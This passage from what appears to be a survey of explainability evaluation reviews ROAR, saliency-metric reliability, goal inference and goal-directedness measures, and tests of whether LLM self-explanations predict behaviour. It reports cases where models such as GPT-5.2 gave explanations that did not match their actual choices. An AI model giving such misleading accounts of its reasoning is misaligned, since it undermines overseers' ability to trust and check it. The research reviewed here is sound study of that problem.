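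The comparison somewhat favours FAX, because FAX checks its drafts with the same editing tool that the benchmark uses to score them. The benchmark also tests each explanation on its own set of predictions, so explanations that make only simple claims get an easier test, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Even with these advantages, more than half of FAX's predictions were wrong.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

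The score in Amidar never counts down in normal play, so the agent may have died early because the screen was unfamiliar, not because it had been using the score. The same objection applies to any test that alters the input, and most of all to tests that grey out or blur pixels, since those images could never occur in the game.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters for image classifiers in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A network's accuracy fell from 76.68% on ordinary photographs to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour. But networks trained from scratch on photographs altered this way reached 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore came from the images being unfamiliar to the network, not from the lost information.

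Their solution is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method under test.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The further it falls, the better the attribution method.

By this measure, several popular attribution methods were no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, did much better.

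### What retraining fails to measure

ROAR tests a retrained network rather than the one being explained. If we retrained the invented robot without the lamp, it would learn to rely on the battery reading and charge just as reliably. ROAR would then rate the lamp as unimportant, even though the original robot doesn't charge without it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant inputs cause this problem, and suggest removing larger and larger shares of the input and looking for a sudden fall in accuracy. For the invented robot, this would show that the lamp and the battery reading matter jointly, but not which of them the original robot used.

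Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that an attribution can score better on ROAR after processing that removes all its information about the model. In their example, an input consists of two coin flips, and the right answer is always the result of the first. The original attribution highlights one flip or the other, depending on the model, while the processed attribution always highlights the first, whatever the model. Removing the first flip makes the answer impossible to learn, so the processed attribution gets the best possible ROAR score.

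Something similar happens with real images. Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps, which can't add information about the network, and compared the ROAR scores before and after. Blurring improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The reason seems to be that blurring makes ROAR remove solid patches, which destroys more of the picture than removing scattered pixels. The shape of the removed area mattered even when the pixels were chosen without using a network. On a dataset of bird photographs, networks retrained without a random half of the pixels were 71% accurate, but only 28% accurate when the missing half was a single random rectangle.

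ROAR therefore measures how useful the removed inputs are for the task, not whether a particular model uses them. For agents, it is often better to edit the situation and let the game draw the new screen, as Atrey and colleagues did. An edited situation can still be unfamiliar to the agent, as the countdown in Amidar shows. An analyst can reduce this problem by choosing edits that could happen in use, such as a lamp failing.

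### Which messages a team of robots relies on

*Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar, 2025) applies removal tests to teams of three, four or five simulated robots. The teams must reach assigned positions without colliding, pass through a narrow gap in formation, or find a landmark. The robots exchange messages through a network that weights each message. An explanation picks out the communication links that most influenced the team.

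Kailas and colleagues measured how much the network's output changed when they removed those links (necessity) and when they kept only those links (sufficiency). They also computed an unfaithfulness score, 1 − e^(−D), where D is the divergence between the original output and the output with only the chosen links. The score is 0 when the two outputs are the same and approaches 1 as D grows.

Kailas and colleagues compared three explanation methods. GraphMask, which either keeps a link or drops it, tended to do worst. GNNExplainer, which gives links intermediate weights, had the best balance of necessity and sufficiency. They then retrained the teams with a penalty for spreading attention evenly over all messages. After retraining, the simplest method, which reports the network's own attention weights, had the best balance and the lowest unfaithfulness.

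The penalty usually had little effect on the teams' performance, though the results for four robots passing through the gap were mixed. Their average reward fell from 44.5 to 32.1, while their success rate rose from 69% to 100%. A more serious concern is that every robot in these experiments normally received messages from all the others, so cutting links probably puts the network in an unfamiliar situation. Some of the measured change may therefore be unrelated to which messages mattered.

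### Whether the measures are reliable

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed methods from psychology, where researchers check whether a test gives consistent results before asking what it measures. They treated each image as an examiner that ranks several saliency methods, using a given measure of faithfulness. They then asked three questions:

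- Do different images rank the saliency methods in the same order?
- Do the scores of different saliency methods rise and fall together from image to image?
- Do different measures give similar scores to the same saliency maps?

To measure how consistent the ranking was across images, they used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance). It is 1 if all images give the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than expected by chance.

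One study tested two measures on an image classifier, using four saliency methods and a simple edge detector as a baseline. One measure alters pixels in order of the importance a saliency method assigns them and averages the drop in the classifier's score. The other alters pixels one at a time and correlates each drop with the pixel's assigned importance. The two measures did not seem to capture the same property. Both varied widely between images and could be unreliable for individual saliency maps. The results also depended on details that papers often leave unexplained, such as whether an altered pixel gets the average colour or a random one.

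Some inconsistency between images may be legitimate, because the best method could differ from image to image. In that case, an average score is little help to someone who needs to trust the explanation of a single decision.

*Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) changes how the classifier is trained to make the rankings more consistent. Like the attention penalty for robot teams, this may help people building a new model, but not an auditor who has to explain an existing one.

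### The choices inside a faithfulness measure

Shanklin and colleagues put the disagreement between measures down to three choices that each measure makes: which altered inputs to compare with the original (ν), how to judge the model's response to each (ℓ), and how to combine the judgements (A). For an explanation e of a model's output, they write:

faithfulness of e = A[ℓ(ω)], with comparisons ω drawn from ν

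They call this the faithfulness functional and use it to express eight existing measures, without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Five of the eight illustrate how much the measures vary.

| Measure | Altered inputs | What counts in the explanation's favour | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes | The attribution predicts the change in score | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Larger drops go with higher total attributions | Correlation |
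| Comprehensiveness | Rationale removed | The score falls | One comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Top-ranked features altered, a few more each time | The score falls | Average |
| Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | The score stays high | One comparison |

The right measure depends on what the explanation means. "The robot charges because of the lamp" could mean that the robot wouldn't charge without the lamp, which comprehensiveness tests, or that the lamp is enough to make the robot charge, which sufficiency tests.

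Shanklin and colleagues reject two other possible sources of disagreement. The first is that researchers have rival concepts of faithfulness, which they reject because all eight measures score an explanation by how the model's output responds to changes in the input. The second is that researchers are measuring the same quantity with different errors, which they reject because each measure defines a different quantity. The first argument depends partly on how the measures were selected, because the functional covers only measures based on a fixed model's outputs. It excludes ROAR, which retrains the model, and would also exclude a test of the model's internal mechanism.

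### Explaining why a lender refused credit

Shanklin and colleagues argue that these choices can be justified by the form of the explanation and what it explains, the rules that govern it, and the purposes it serves. They apply these three considerations to the notices in which US lenders explain why they refused credit. The official interpretation of the rules requires the stated reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually scored. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination and help applicants correct errors or improve their applications.

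In 2022, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select the reasons. Their method groups related facts into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It switches the factors from the reference values to the applicant's values one by one, in every possible order, and averages each factor's effect on the score. These averages are called Shapley values, and the notice names the factors with the largest ones.

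Shanklin and colleagues argue that the method's reference profile should be an applicant who only just qualified. A notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and one of the regulator's examples compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. Such a reference also shows applicants where they fell short. The bank's method permits this choice, but its published illustration uses a stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor.

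Another choice is how to treat factors that have an effect only in combination. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk score if corrected alone |
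|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help more. The applicant would have no reason to check the record of credit use, even if it was wrong. But ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting just one changes nothing, so neither would count as a reason. The rules don't specify how to divide joint effects. Shanklin and colleagues leave that question open and leave the choices of judgement and combination for future work.

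### Whether the measures are fit for use

Other researchers draw a harsher conclusion from the disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which found that some fidelity measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also cite 2025 work by Azzolin and colleagues, who questioned whether faithfulness is a sensible design goal for graph neural networks, the type of network Kailas and colleagues studied.

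Shanklin and colleagues have a good answer to the complaint that different measures give different rankings. The measures may capture different things, as a thermometer and a barometer do, so disagreement alone is no reason to discard either. This doesn't address the finding by Tomsett and colleagues that a single measure can rank the same methods differently from image to image, or change its result with the colour of the altered pixels. Shanklin and colleagues say that reliability is a separate question. A measure therefore needs both a justification for its choices and evidence that its results are stable.

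Someone who is free to choose a measure after seeing the scores may well find one that favours the explanation they prefer, much as a company can search for a surrogate that looks fair. Shanklin and colleagues recommend reporting the chosen measure and its justification. It would be safer still to settle both before computing any scores.

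## Explaining an agent by its goals

People usually explain each other's behaviour by what they want, and they often do the same with machines. "It wants to deliver as many items as possible" is shorter than a list of rules and also covers situations that nobody has listed. But predicting behaviour from a goal also requires an assumption about how well the agent pursues it. With this goal, the invented warehouse robot will charge when its battery is low if it plans a whole day ahead, as candidate D predicts. If it looks only one step ahead, it will never charge, because charging delivers no items, and candidate C describes it better.

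A common assumption is that the agent tends to choose better actions but sometimes makes mistakes:

probability of action a in situation s = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / (sum of exp(β × Q(s, a′)) over all actions a′)

Q(s, a) is how much of the goal the agent can expect to achieve after taking action a in state s, and β measures how rational the agent is. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and at a very high β it almost always takes the best action. When the invented robot had a low battery and was carrying a load, it charged four times out of five. If charging is worth one unit more than delivering and there is no third option, β = ln 4, or about 1.39, gives exactly that proportion. An analyst can score the goal and β together as a candidate explanation, like any other.

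### Desires and intentions in a policy graph

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues don't assume a value of β. They estimate from recordings how the agent behaves, then check a person's guesses about its goals against the result. Their test case is Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, collect the soup with a dish and deliver it to a serving hatch. The method has five steps:

1. Choose predicates that describe a situation, such as what the agent is holding, the state of each pot and the next move towards each kind of object. Situations with the same description count as one.
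2. Record the agent, here for 1,500 games of up to 400 steps, and count. The counts give P(s), how often situation s occurs, and P(s′, a | s), the chance that the agent takes action a in s and ends up in s′.
3. Define a desire d as a set of situations and an action. For serving soup, the agent is holding soup and facing the hatch, and the action is "interact".
4. Compute the intention I_d(s), which is the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil d from situation s.
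5. Attribute the intention to the agent only where I_d(s) reaches a commitment threshold C.

Step 4 works backwards from the desire. Suppose an agent holding soup at the hatch serves it 90% of the time and otherwise never does. If an agent one tile away moves to the hatch 80% of the time and otherwise never gets there, its intention to serve is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. When there are several routes to the hatch, the method adds up their probabilities, and it stops following a route once its contribution falls below a threshold, usually 0.0001. In one real case, an agent standing at a finished pot with a dish had an intention to serve of 0.82. According to the graph, its likely plan was to take the soup, go right, go down and serve.

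Two scores summarise the result:

- Interpretability is the share of time the agent spends in situations with an attributed intention.
- Reliability is the average probability that the agent fulfils an attributed intention.

Raising C increases reliability but lowers interpretability. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested three desires: to serve soup, to start cooking in an empty pot, and to add an onion to a pot already in use. In the Random 0 layout, a counter separates the cooks, and one has to pass onions and dishes to the other. At C = 0.5, the agent on the side with the pots had an attributed intention 77% of the time and a reliability of 91%. Its partner could not reach the pots or the hatch, so none of the three desires explained the partner's behaviour. An analyst would have to add other desires, such as putting an onion on the counter.

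The scores can reveal a failure that isn't apparent from the reward. In another layout, a pair of agents earned a respectable reward, but one of them was never in a position to fulfil any of the three desires. It behaved randomly while its partner did all the work.

Reliability can't fall below 50% here, because the average includes only situations above the threshold, so a score of 91% is less impressive than it sounds. Even an agent that acted at random scored high on reliability, though it had an attributed intention less than 0.1% of the time in the simplest layout. Both scores also come from the graph, so if the agent's choices depend on something the predicates leave out, the real rate of fulfilment could be different. An analyst would have to check it in new games.

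Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe intentions as desires the agent will probably fulfil soon, but their formula has no time limit. The invented robot always charges sooner or later, so by this formula it intends to charge even when it has just finished charging. A time limit would fix that case, but it wouldn't separate goals from side effects, since the robot also reliably wears down its wheels.

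The method seems most useful for finding behaviour that the proposed goals don't explain. In one game, it attributed no intention to an agent from about step 200 to step 280. Both pots were full of soup, and the agent was waiting for a dish that its partner didn't pass. Later the agent held soup but kept turning to an onion on the counter instead of serving. This situation had never occurred in the recorded games.

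### Choosing the description

The graph depends on the predicates, so Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues compared four descriptions of the same games. The basic one covers the agent's own item, the pots and the directions to objects. The others add the partner's item, the partner's position or both.

They used two measures that need no guesses about desires. The first, entropy, measures how uncertain the next step is given the description, and it splits into uncertainty about the agent's action and uncertainty about the situation that follows. An agent choosing at random among the game's six actions has an action entropy of 2.58 bits. The second, the return gap, compares the agent's return with that of a surrogate that draws its actions from the graph. The paper's table reverses the sign of its formula, so a negative number below means the surrogate had a lower return than the agent.

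| Layout | Description | Action entropy | Next-situation entropy | Return gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Basic | 1.46 | 0.52 | −60.96 |
| Simple | With partner's item | 1.41 | 0.74 | −34.66 |
| Simple | With partner's position | 1.38 | 0.72 | −25.26 |
| Simple | With both | 1.31 | 0.90 | −7.36 |
| Random 0 | Basic | 1.70 | 0.48 | −107.99 |
| Random 0 | With partner's item | 1.57 | 0.68 | −107.99 |
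| Random 0 | With partner's position | 1.65 | 0.79 | +0.61 |
| Random 0 | With both | 1.49 | 0.91 | +8.61 |

These figures are for an agent trained to cooperate with an imitation of human players. In Random 0, the original pair earned 107.99, so the surrogate earned nothing under the first two descriptions. Adding the partner's position restored the original reward, while adding the partner's item made no difference to it. The partner's item lowered action entropy more, so an analyst relying on that measure would have chosen the addition that did not improve the reward. Interpretability and reliability hardly differed between the four descriptions in this layout, which surprised Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues. The return gap is not a dependable guide either. For another agent in the same layout, it was −19.75 with both the poorest and the richest description.

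An invented traffic light example illustrates the weakness of entropy. The light is red 50% of the time, yellow 45% and green 5%. The agent earns a reward for going up on green and a penalty for going up on red, and no other move affects its reward. It follows an optimal policy, always going up on green and left on yellow, and choosing at random between left, down and right on red. One description separates green from the other two colours, and another separates red from the other two.

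| Description | Average action entropy | What a surrogate does on green |
|---|---|---|
| Green / red or yellow | 0.85 nats | Always goes up |
| Red / yellow or green | 0.71 nats | Goes up 10% of the time |

A nat is about 1.44 bits. The paper's figure of 0.89 for the first description isn't weighted by how often the situations occur, but weighting doesn't change the ranking. The second description scores better on entropy, although a surrogate built on it misses nine tenths of the reward. It removes the uncertainty between red and yellow, where the choice among the agent's usual actions doesn't matter, and adds uncertainty on green, where it does. An analyst needs some idea of the agent's goal to know which uncertainty matters.

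### Why behaviour does not single out a goal

In a policy graph, a person proposes the agent's goals. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work them out automatically by searching for a reward function that explains the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that neither fit nor simplicity is enough to identify these goals.

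They represent an agent by a reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and mistakes. A pair (p, R) explains the policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that, for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that (p, R) explains π. The proof is that the planner can ignore R and always output π.

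A preference for simple explanations might be expected to exclude such tricks, but three trivial pairs are very simple:

| Planner | Reward function | As an explanation of the invented robot |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs π whatever the reward | Zero for everything | "It wants nothing and just acts this way." |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, otherwise 0 | "It wants to do exactly what it does." |
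| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, otherwise 0 | "It hates what it does and always does what it hates most." |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, and their argument runs as follows:

1. Take the simplest pair that explains the policy.
2. Applying its planner to its reward function produces π, and this takes only a short extra instruction.
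3. Another short instruction turns π into any of the three trivial pairs.
4. Each trivial pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.

The argument assumes a programming language in which these instructions are short, as they should be in any reasonable language. The same reasoning applies to reversed goals. If planner p and reward function R fit the behaviour, so do the opposite reward function and a planner that reverses it before planning. The invented robot may want to deliver items and plan well, or it may want to leave them undelivered and plan as badly as possible.

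This problem is harder than the tie between D and E, which an analyst could resolve by observing the agent when the lamp is broken. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the analyst already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so the rival pairs always predict the same action.

They also conjecture that the pair most people would call correct is more complex than the trivial ones. Their reasons concern humans. A full account of a person's planner would have to specify every bias, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. A learned agent might be simpler. If a game-playing agent plans almost perfectly, "it maximises the score" could be the shortest description of its policy. Even then, the trivial pairs would be at least roughly as simple, because they could use the same short description of π.

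One response is to assume that the agent is roughly rational, for instance by using the formula above with a positive β. This excludes the trivial planners that ignore or reverse the goal, but it leads to wrong conclusions about the goals of agents that make the same mistake repeatedly. When the lamp broke, the invented robot stopped charging. An analyst who assumed rationality would conclude that staying charged was not one of its goals, when it might have that goal but be unable to find the dock.

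Another reply is to collect data from several environments, which can identify the goal of an agent known to be optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this doesn't necessarily work when the planner is unknown, because a planner that ignores the goal can also fit the behaviour in each new environment. They also consider requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, but a combination of trivial planner-reward pairs, each used in different situations, could probably get around this requirement.

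Looking inside an agent may help identify the goal behind its behaviour. In one example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and be judging her chances by the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that he will win. If Alice were a computer program, its code could show whether she based her estimate on the cards or on Bob's confidence, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. This works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and a neural network's internal values don't have names.

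Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring goals requires normative assumptions about what counts as rational or as a likely goal. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. People share many of them, which is presumably why they often agree about what others want. A learned agent's goal can differ from the reward used in training, even though that reward is an obvious candidate. The agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun, for example, had learned something else. An explanation that names a goal should therefore also state the assumed planner.

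### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Some researchers ask whether any goal explains a system better than an account without goals. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation. A "device" reacts to its inputs by fixed rules, and an "agent" acts to achieve something. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it heats when the room is too cold" and "it keeps the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple. With equal prior odds, Bayes' rule gives:

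probability of agent = P(actions | agent) / (P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device))

The test used a grid with four coloured balloons. In a device explanation, each move depends on the last move and whatever is directly ahead. In an agent explanation, the system heads for one of the balloons, usually by a shortest route but with some rate of error. The probability of the actions under each kind of explanation is an average over many explanations of that kind, so a kind that could fit almost any path gets little credit for fitting the actual one. The table gives −ln P(actions) for each kind, so lower is better.

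| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the path that changes direction, the agent explanation scores better than the device explanation only if the goal can change. With a fixed goal, it scores 92.14. For the random path, the method gives the device explanation a probability of 92%, but assigning equal probability to each of the four moves would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.63, which is better than either explanation. The method picks the better of the two explanations but doesn't show whether either is good. It also avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem only by fixing the planner and limiting the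 possible goals to four.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with random choice instead. They use the formula with β and choose the β that predicts the behaviour best:

goal-directedness = average of [ln(predicted probability of the action) − ln(1 / number of actions)], added up over the decisions in a run

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best β gives a predicted probability of 80% for that move, and so an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two options.

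Two of Armstrong and Mindermann's trivial explanations reappear here. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, because β can be negative. And any agent that always makes the same choice in a given situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving scores like the mouse's a minus sign. They avoid the second problem by defining goals over outcomes, excluding the agent's own actions. For the same reason, they don't think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be very informative.

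They tested the measure on a small grid with a cliff, where an agent has to reach a goal square despite wind. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent act at random more often. When they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, an optimal agent's score for the true goal also fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. But the score stayed high when they used a neural network to find the best-fitting goal. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the one that defined its reward explained its behaviour better.

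The two measures can disagree about a reflex. A mouse that automatically turns towards the smell of cheese gets the maximum score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which compares the goal only with random choice, but Orseau and colleagues' method might well classify it as a device. That method is therefore more useful for deciding whether a goal explains anything that a simple rule doesn't. MacDermott and colleagues' measure works with a wider range of goals, but it requires running policies in the environment and is hard to compute for large problems. Its scores also apply only to the situations the agent usually meets.

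### Goals in language-model agents

An agent can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't try hard enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by measuring ability first:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

In one task, a model has to pick two blocks and stack them into the tallest possible tower. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement is noisy. The model's capability is measured first, by asking it only to estimate a block's height and recording its errors. A simulated builder then makes errors of the same size and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated builder's 18 cm and the model's 17 cm, the model's goal-directedness is (17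 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 2/3.

The tests covered eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all released by early 2025, so the scores don't describe current models. Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when it had to estimate heights as part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models' ranking was roughly the same across four tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a stable property of the model.

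Measuring ability separately gives independent evidence about the planner, which could help answer Armstrong and Mindermann, but only if the model tries its best on the small tasks. That is again an assumption about its motives, since a low score could also mean that the model is pursuing something else. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep answers short or finish quickly, which would discourage the models from repeating measurements.

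In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also look inside the model. Their agent navigates a grid towards a goal, and they compare its moves with the best possible ones. They found that its internal activity contains a rough map that includes its own position and the goal's, and that its actions are broadly consistent with this map. If a wrong turn makes sense on the agent's inaccurate map, that is evidence of a mistaken belief rather than a different goal, a distinction that behaviour alone can't settle. When the model reasons before acting, its internal activity shifts from representing the map towards representing the next move, so the result may depend on when the researcher looks.

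Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any of these methods measures an objective property. They argue that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and that the result changes with how finely the analyst specifies the goal. For example, a mouse that goes to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese or just something yellow. Measurements on the grid with the cliff showed this effect, since a narrower goal fitted better than the official one. Their conclusion seems right about a single score with no stated alternatives. It is a weaker objection to comparing definite goals, because an analyst can replace the cheese with something else yellow and see where the mouse goes.

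Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to read goals from inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that goals have no unique signature in a network, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. This is a good reason not to expect one detector to work on every network, but it doesn't rule out finding a goal in a particular agent's activity while it works, as Arghal and colleagues did.

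## Explanations in words, scored by what they let a reader predict

An explanation in ordinary sentences doesn't specify exactly which actions it permits, so its fit and precision depend on how an analyst interprets it. Suppose somebody says of the invented warehouse robot, "It looks after its battery and otherwise gets on with its deliveries." One reader may take this to mean that the robot charges whenever its battery is low, which reproduces 99 of the 100 logged decisions. Another may assume that the robot first delivers whatever it is carrying, which reproduces 96.

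Tests designed for more structured explanations don't solve this. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) checks whether language models' explanations match their behaviour, for example by removing the words a model listed as important and checking whether its answer changes. Faithfulness varied with the model and the dataset, and the paper concluded that there is no reason to trust free-form explanations, which these checks can't test.

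### The prediction test

The usual remedy is to score a text by how much it helps a reader predict the agent. The reader can be a person or a language model, and the test has four steps:

1. Show the reader one situation and what the agent did in it.
2. Ask the reader to predict what the agent will do in similar new situations.
3. Add the agent's explanation of the first situation and ask for the predictions again, from the same reader or a comparable one.
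4. Run the agent in the new situations and compare the accuracy of the two sets of predictions.

Suppose a reader predicts 14 of the invented robot's next 20 actions correctly without an explanation and 18 with one. The explanation raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.90. This gain of 0.20 is two thirds of the largest possible gain, 0.30.

The new situations matter because an explanation of a decision often reveals the decision. A reader who sees "it charged because its battery was low" can say that the robot charged without understanding the explanation.

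### Convincing explanations and predictive ones

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied an early version of this test to free-form text, without the comparison in step 3. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer questions and explain their answers. Other prompts then produced up to ten related questions for each explanation, and a reader judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied. They defined two scores:

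- Simulation precision is the share of these predictions that match the model's real answers, leaving out questions where the explanation implies no answer.
- Simulation generality is 1 minus the average similarity between the questions that the explanation does cover.

Simulation precision counts correct predictions, so it is closer to fit on new cases than to precision in process mining, which counts excluded behaviour. Generality is a separate measure because an explanation could score well on simulation precision by covering only near-copies of the original question.

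In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it would lead a reader to predict wrongly that GPT-4 would give the same answer about pork belly. GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there.

One task used yes-or-no questions that require several facts (StrategyQA), and the other asked which of two replies people had preferred (SHP). People recruited online made the predictions for StrategyQA, and GPT-4 made them for SHP.

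| Task | Model | Precision, explanation before the answer | Precision, explanation after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| StrategyQA | GPT-4 | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| SHP | GPT-3.5 | 86.3% | 85.2% |
| SHP | GPT-4 | 93.0% | 91.5% |

Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between explanations written before the answer and those written after it. They had expected the earlier ones to do better, since the model can use them to reach its answer. To check the measure, they also made a model justify an answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure detects very bad explanations.

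Chen and colleagues then asked people how plausible the explanations were. Plausibility had almost no correlation with simulation precision (0.012 or 0.021, depending on the method), although different people's ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38. Each precision score came from a handful of questions, so noise would weaken any measured correlation, but a strong relationship should still have been visible. They conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more predictive.

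The precision figures are hard to interpret because guessing would be right half the time on either task, and a reader who knows something about Morocco can often predict GPT-4's answer without any explanation.

### Subtracting what the reader already knows

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, include the missing comparison. Their score is the fraction of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

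normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A score of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative score means it misled the reader.

The 18 language models tested included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have successors. The models judged questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave, or whom a self-driving car should save. Each of the 7,000 new cases came from the same dataset as the original case and differed from that case in at most two features. Five language models, including some of the 18 tested, acted as readers.

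Every model's explanations improved readers' prediction accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gain was between 11.0% and 36.5%, and the best models' explanations corrected about a third of the readers' errors. The average gain was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on the self-driving dilemmas.

The average also hides the 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, in which all five readers made the wrong prediction after seeing the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove on, and explained that it avoids taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question, so this was probably not a random slip.

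Models don't always hide sensitive reasons in this way. When models predicted income, changing the person's sex, race or age did not make a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their education did. Mayne and colleagues infer that most failures in their tests occurred because the models had difficulty describing complicated judgements.

Some failures also occur because models answer inconsistently. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that this makes existing faithfulness tests unsuitable for self-explanations, because a model can give a different answer and explanation each time it is asked the same question. Mayne and colleagues measured the effect for two models. A reader who always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached a gain of 77.8% for one and 91.0% for the other. The explanations achieved about 35% for both, so inconsistency explains less than half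 of the shortfall. *From Plausible to Actionable* also notes that asking for an explanation can change a model's performance, in which case the explanation describes a slightly different agent from the one in normal use.

### When the reader is a person

An explanation may help a language model predict another model's behaviour much more than it helps a person. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both kinds of reader on StrategyQA.

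| Reader | Gain in accuracy from explanations |
|---|---|
| Weaker language model | About 30 percentage points |
| Stronger language model | About 15 percentage points |
| 28 people | 2 percentage points (61.4% to 63.4%) |

The figure for people covers only GPT-4's explanations, while the other figures also cover two more models. It amounts to about 14 extra correct answers in 700, which could easily be chance. But people's confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations that raise confidence this much while barely improving accuracy could do harm, because people may stop checking what the agent does.

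The participants' notes show how this can happen. They did well when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, but sometimes they dropped a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail. For example, after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant changed a correct prediction about police officers to a wrong one.

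The language models' gains may have come partly from answering more often. They could decline to guess when they thought the information was insufficient, and an explanation may have encouraged them to guess. Their yes-or-no predictions also matched people's only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but that was on the narrower question of what an explanation implies. A score from a model reader is therefore weak evidence that a text will help a human operator.

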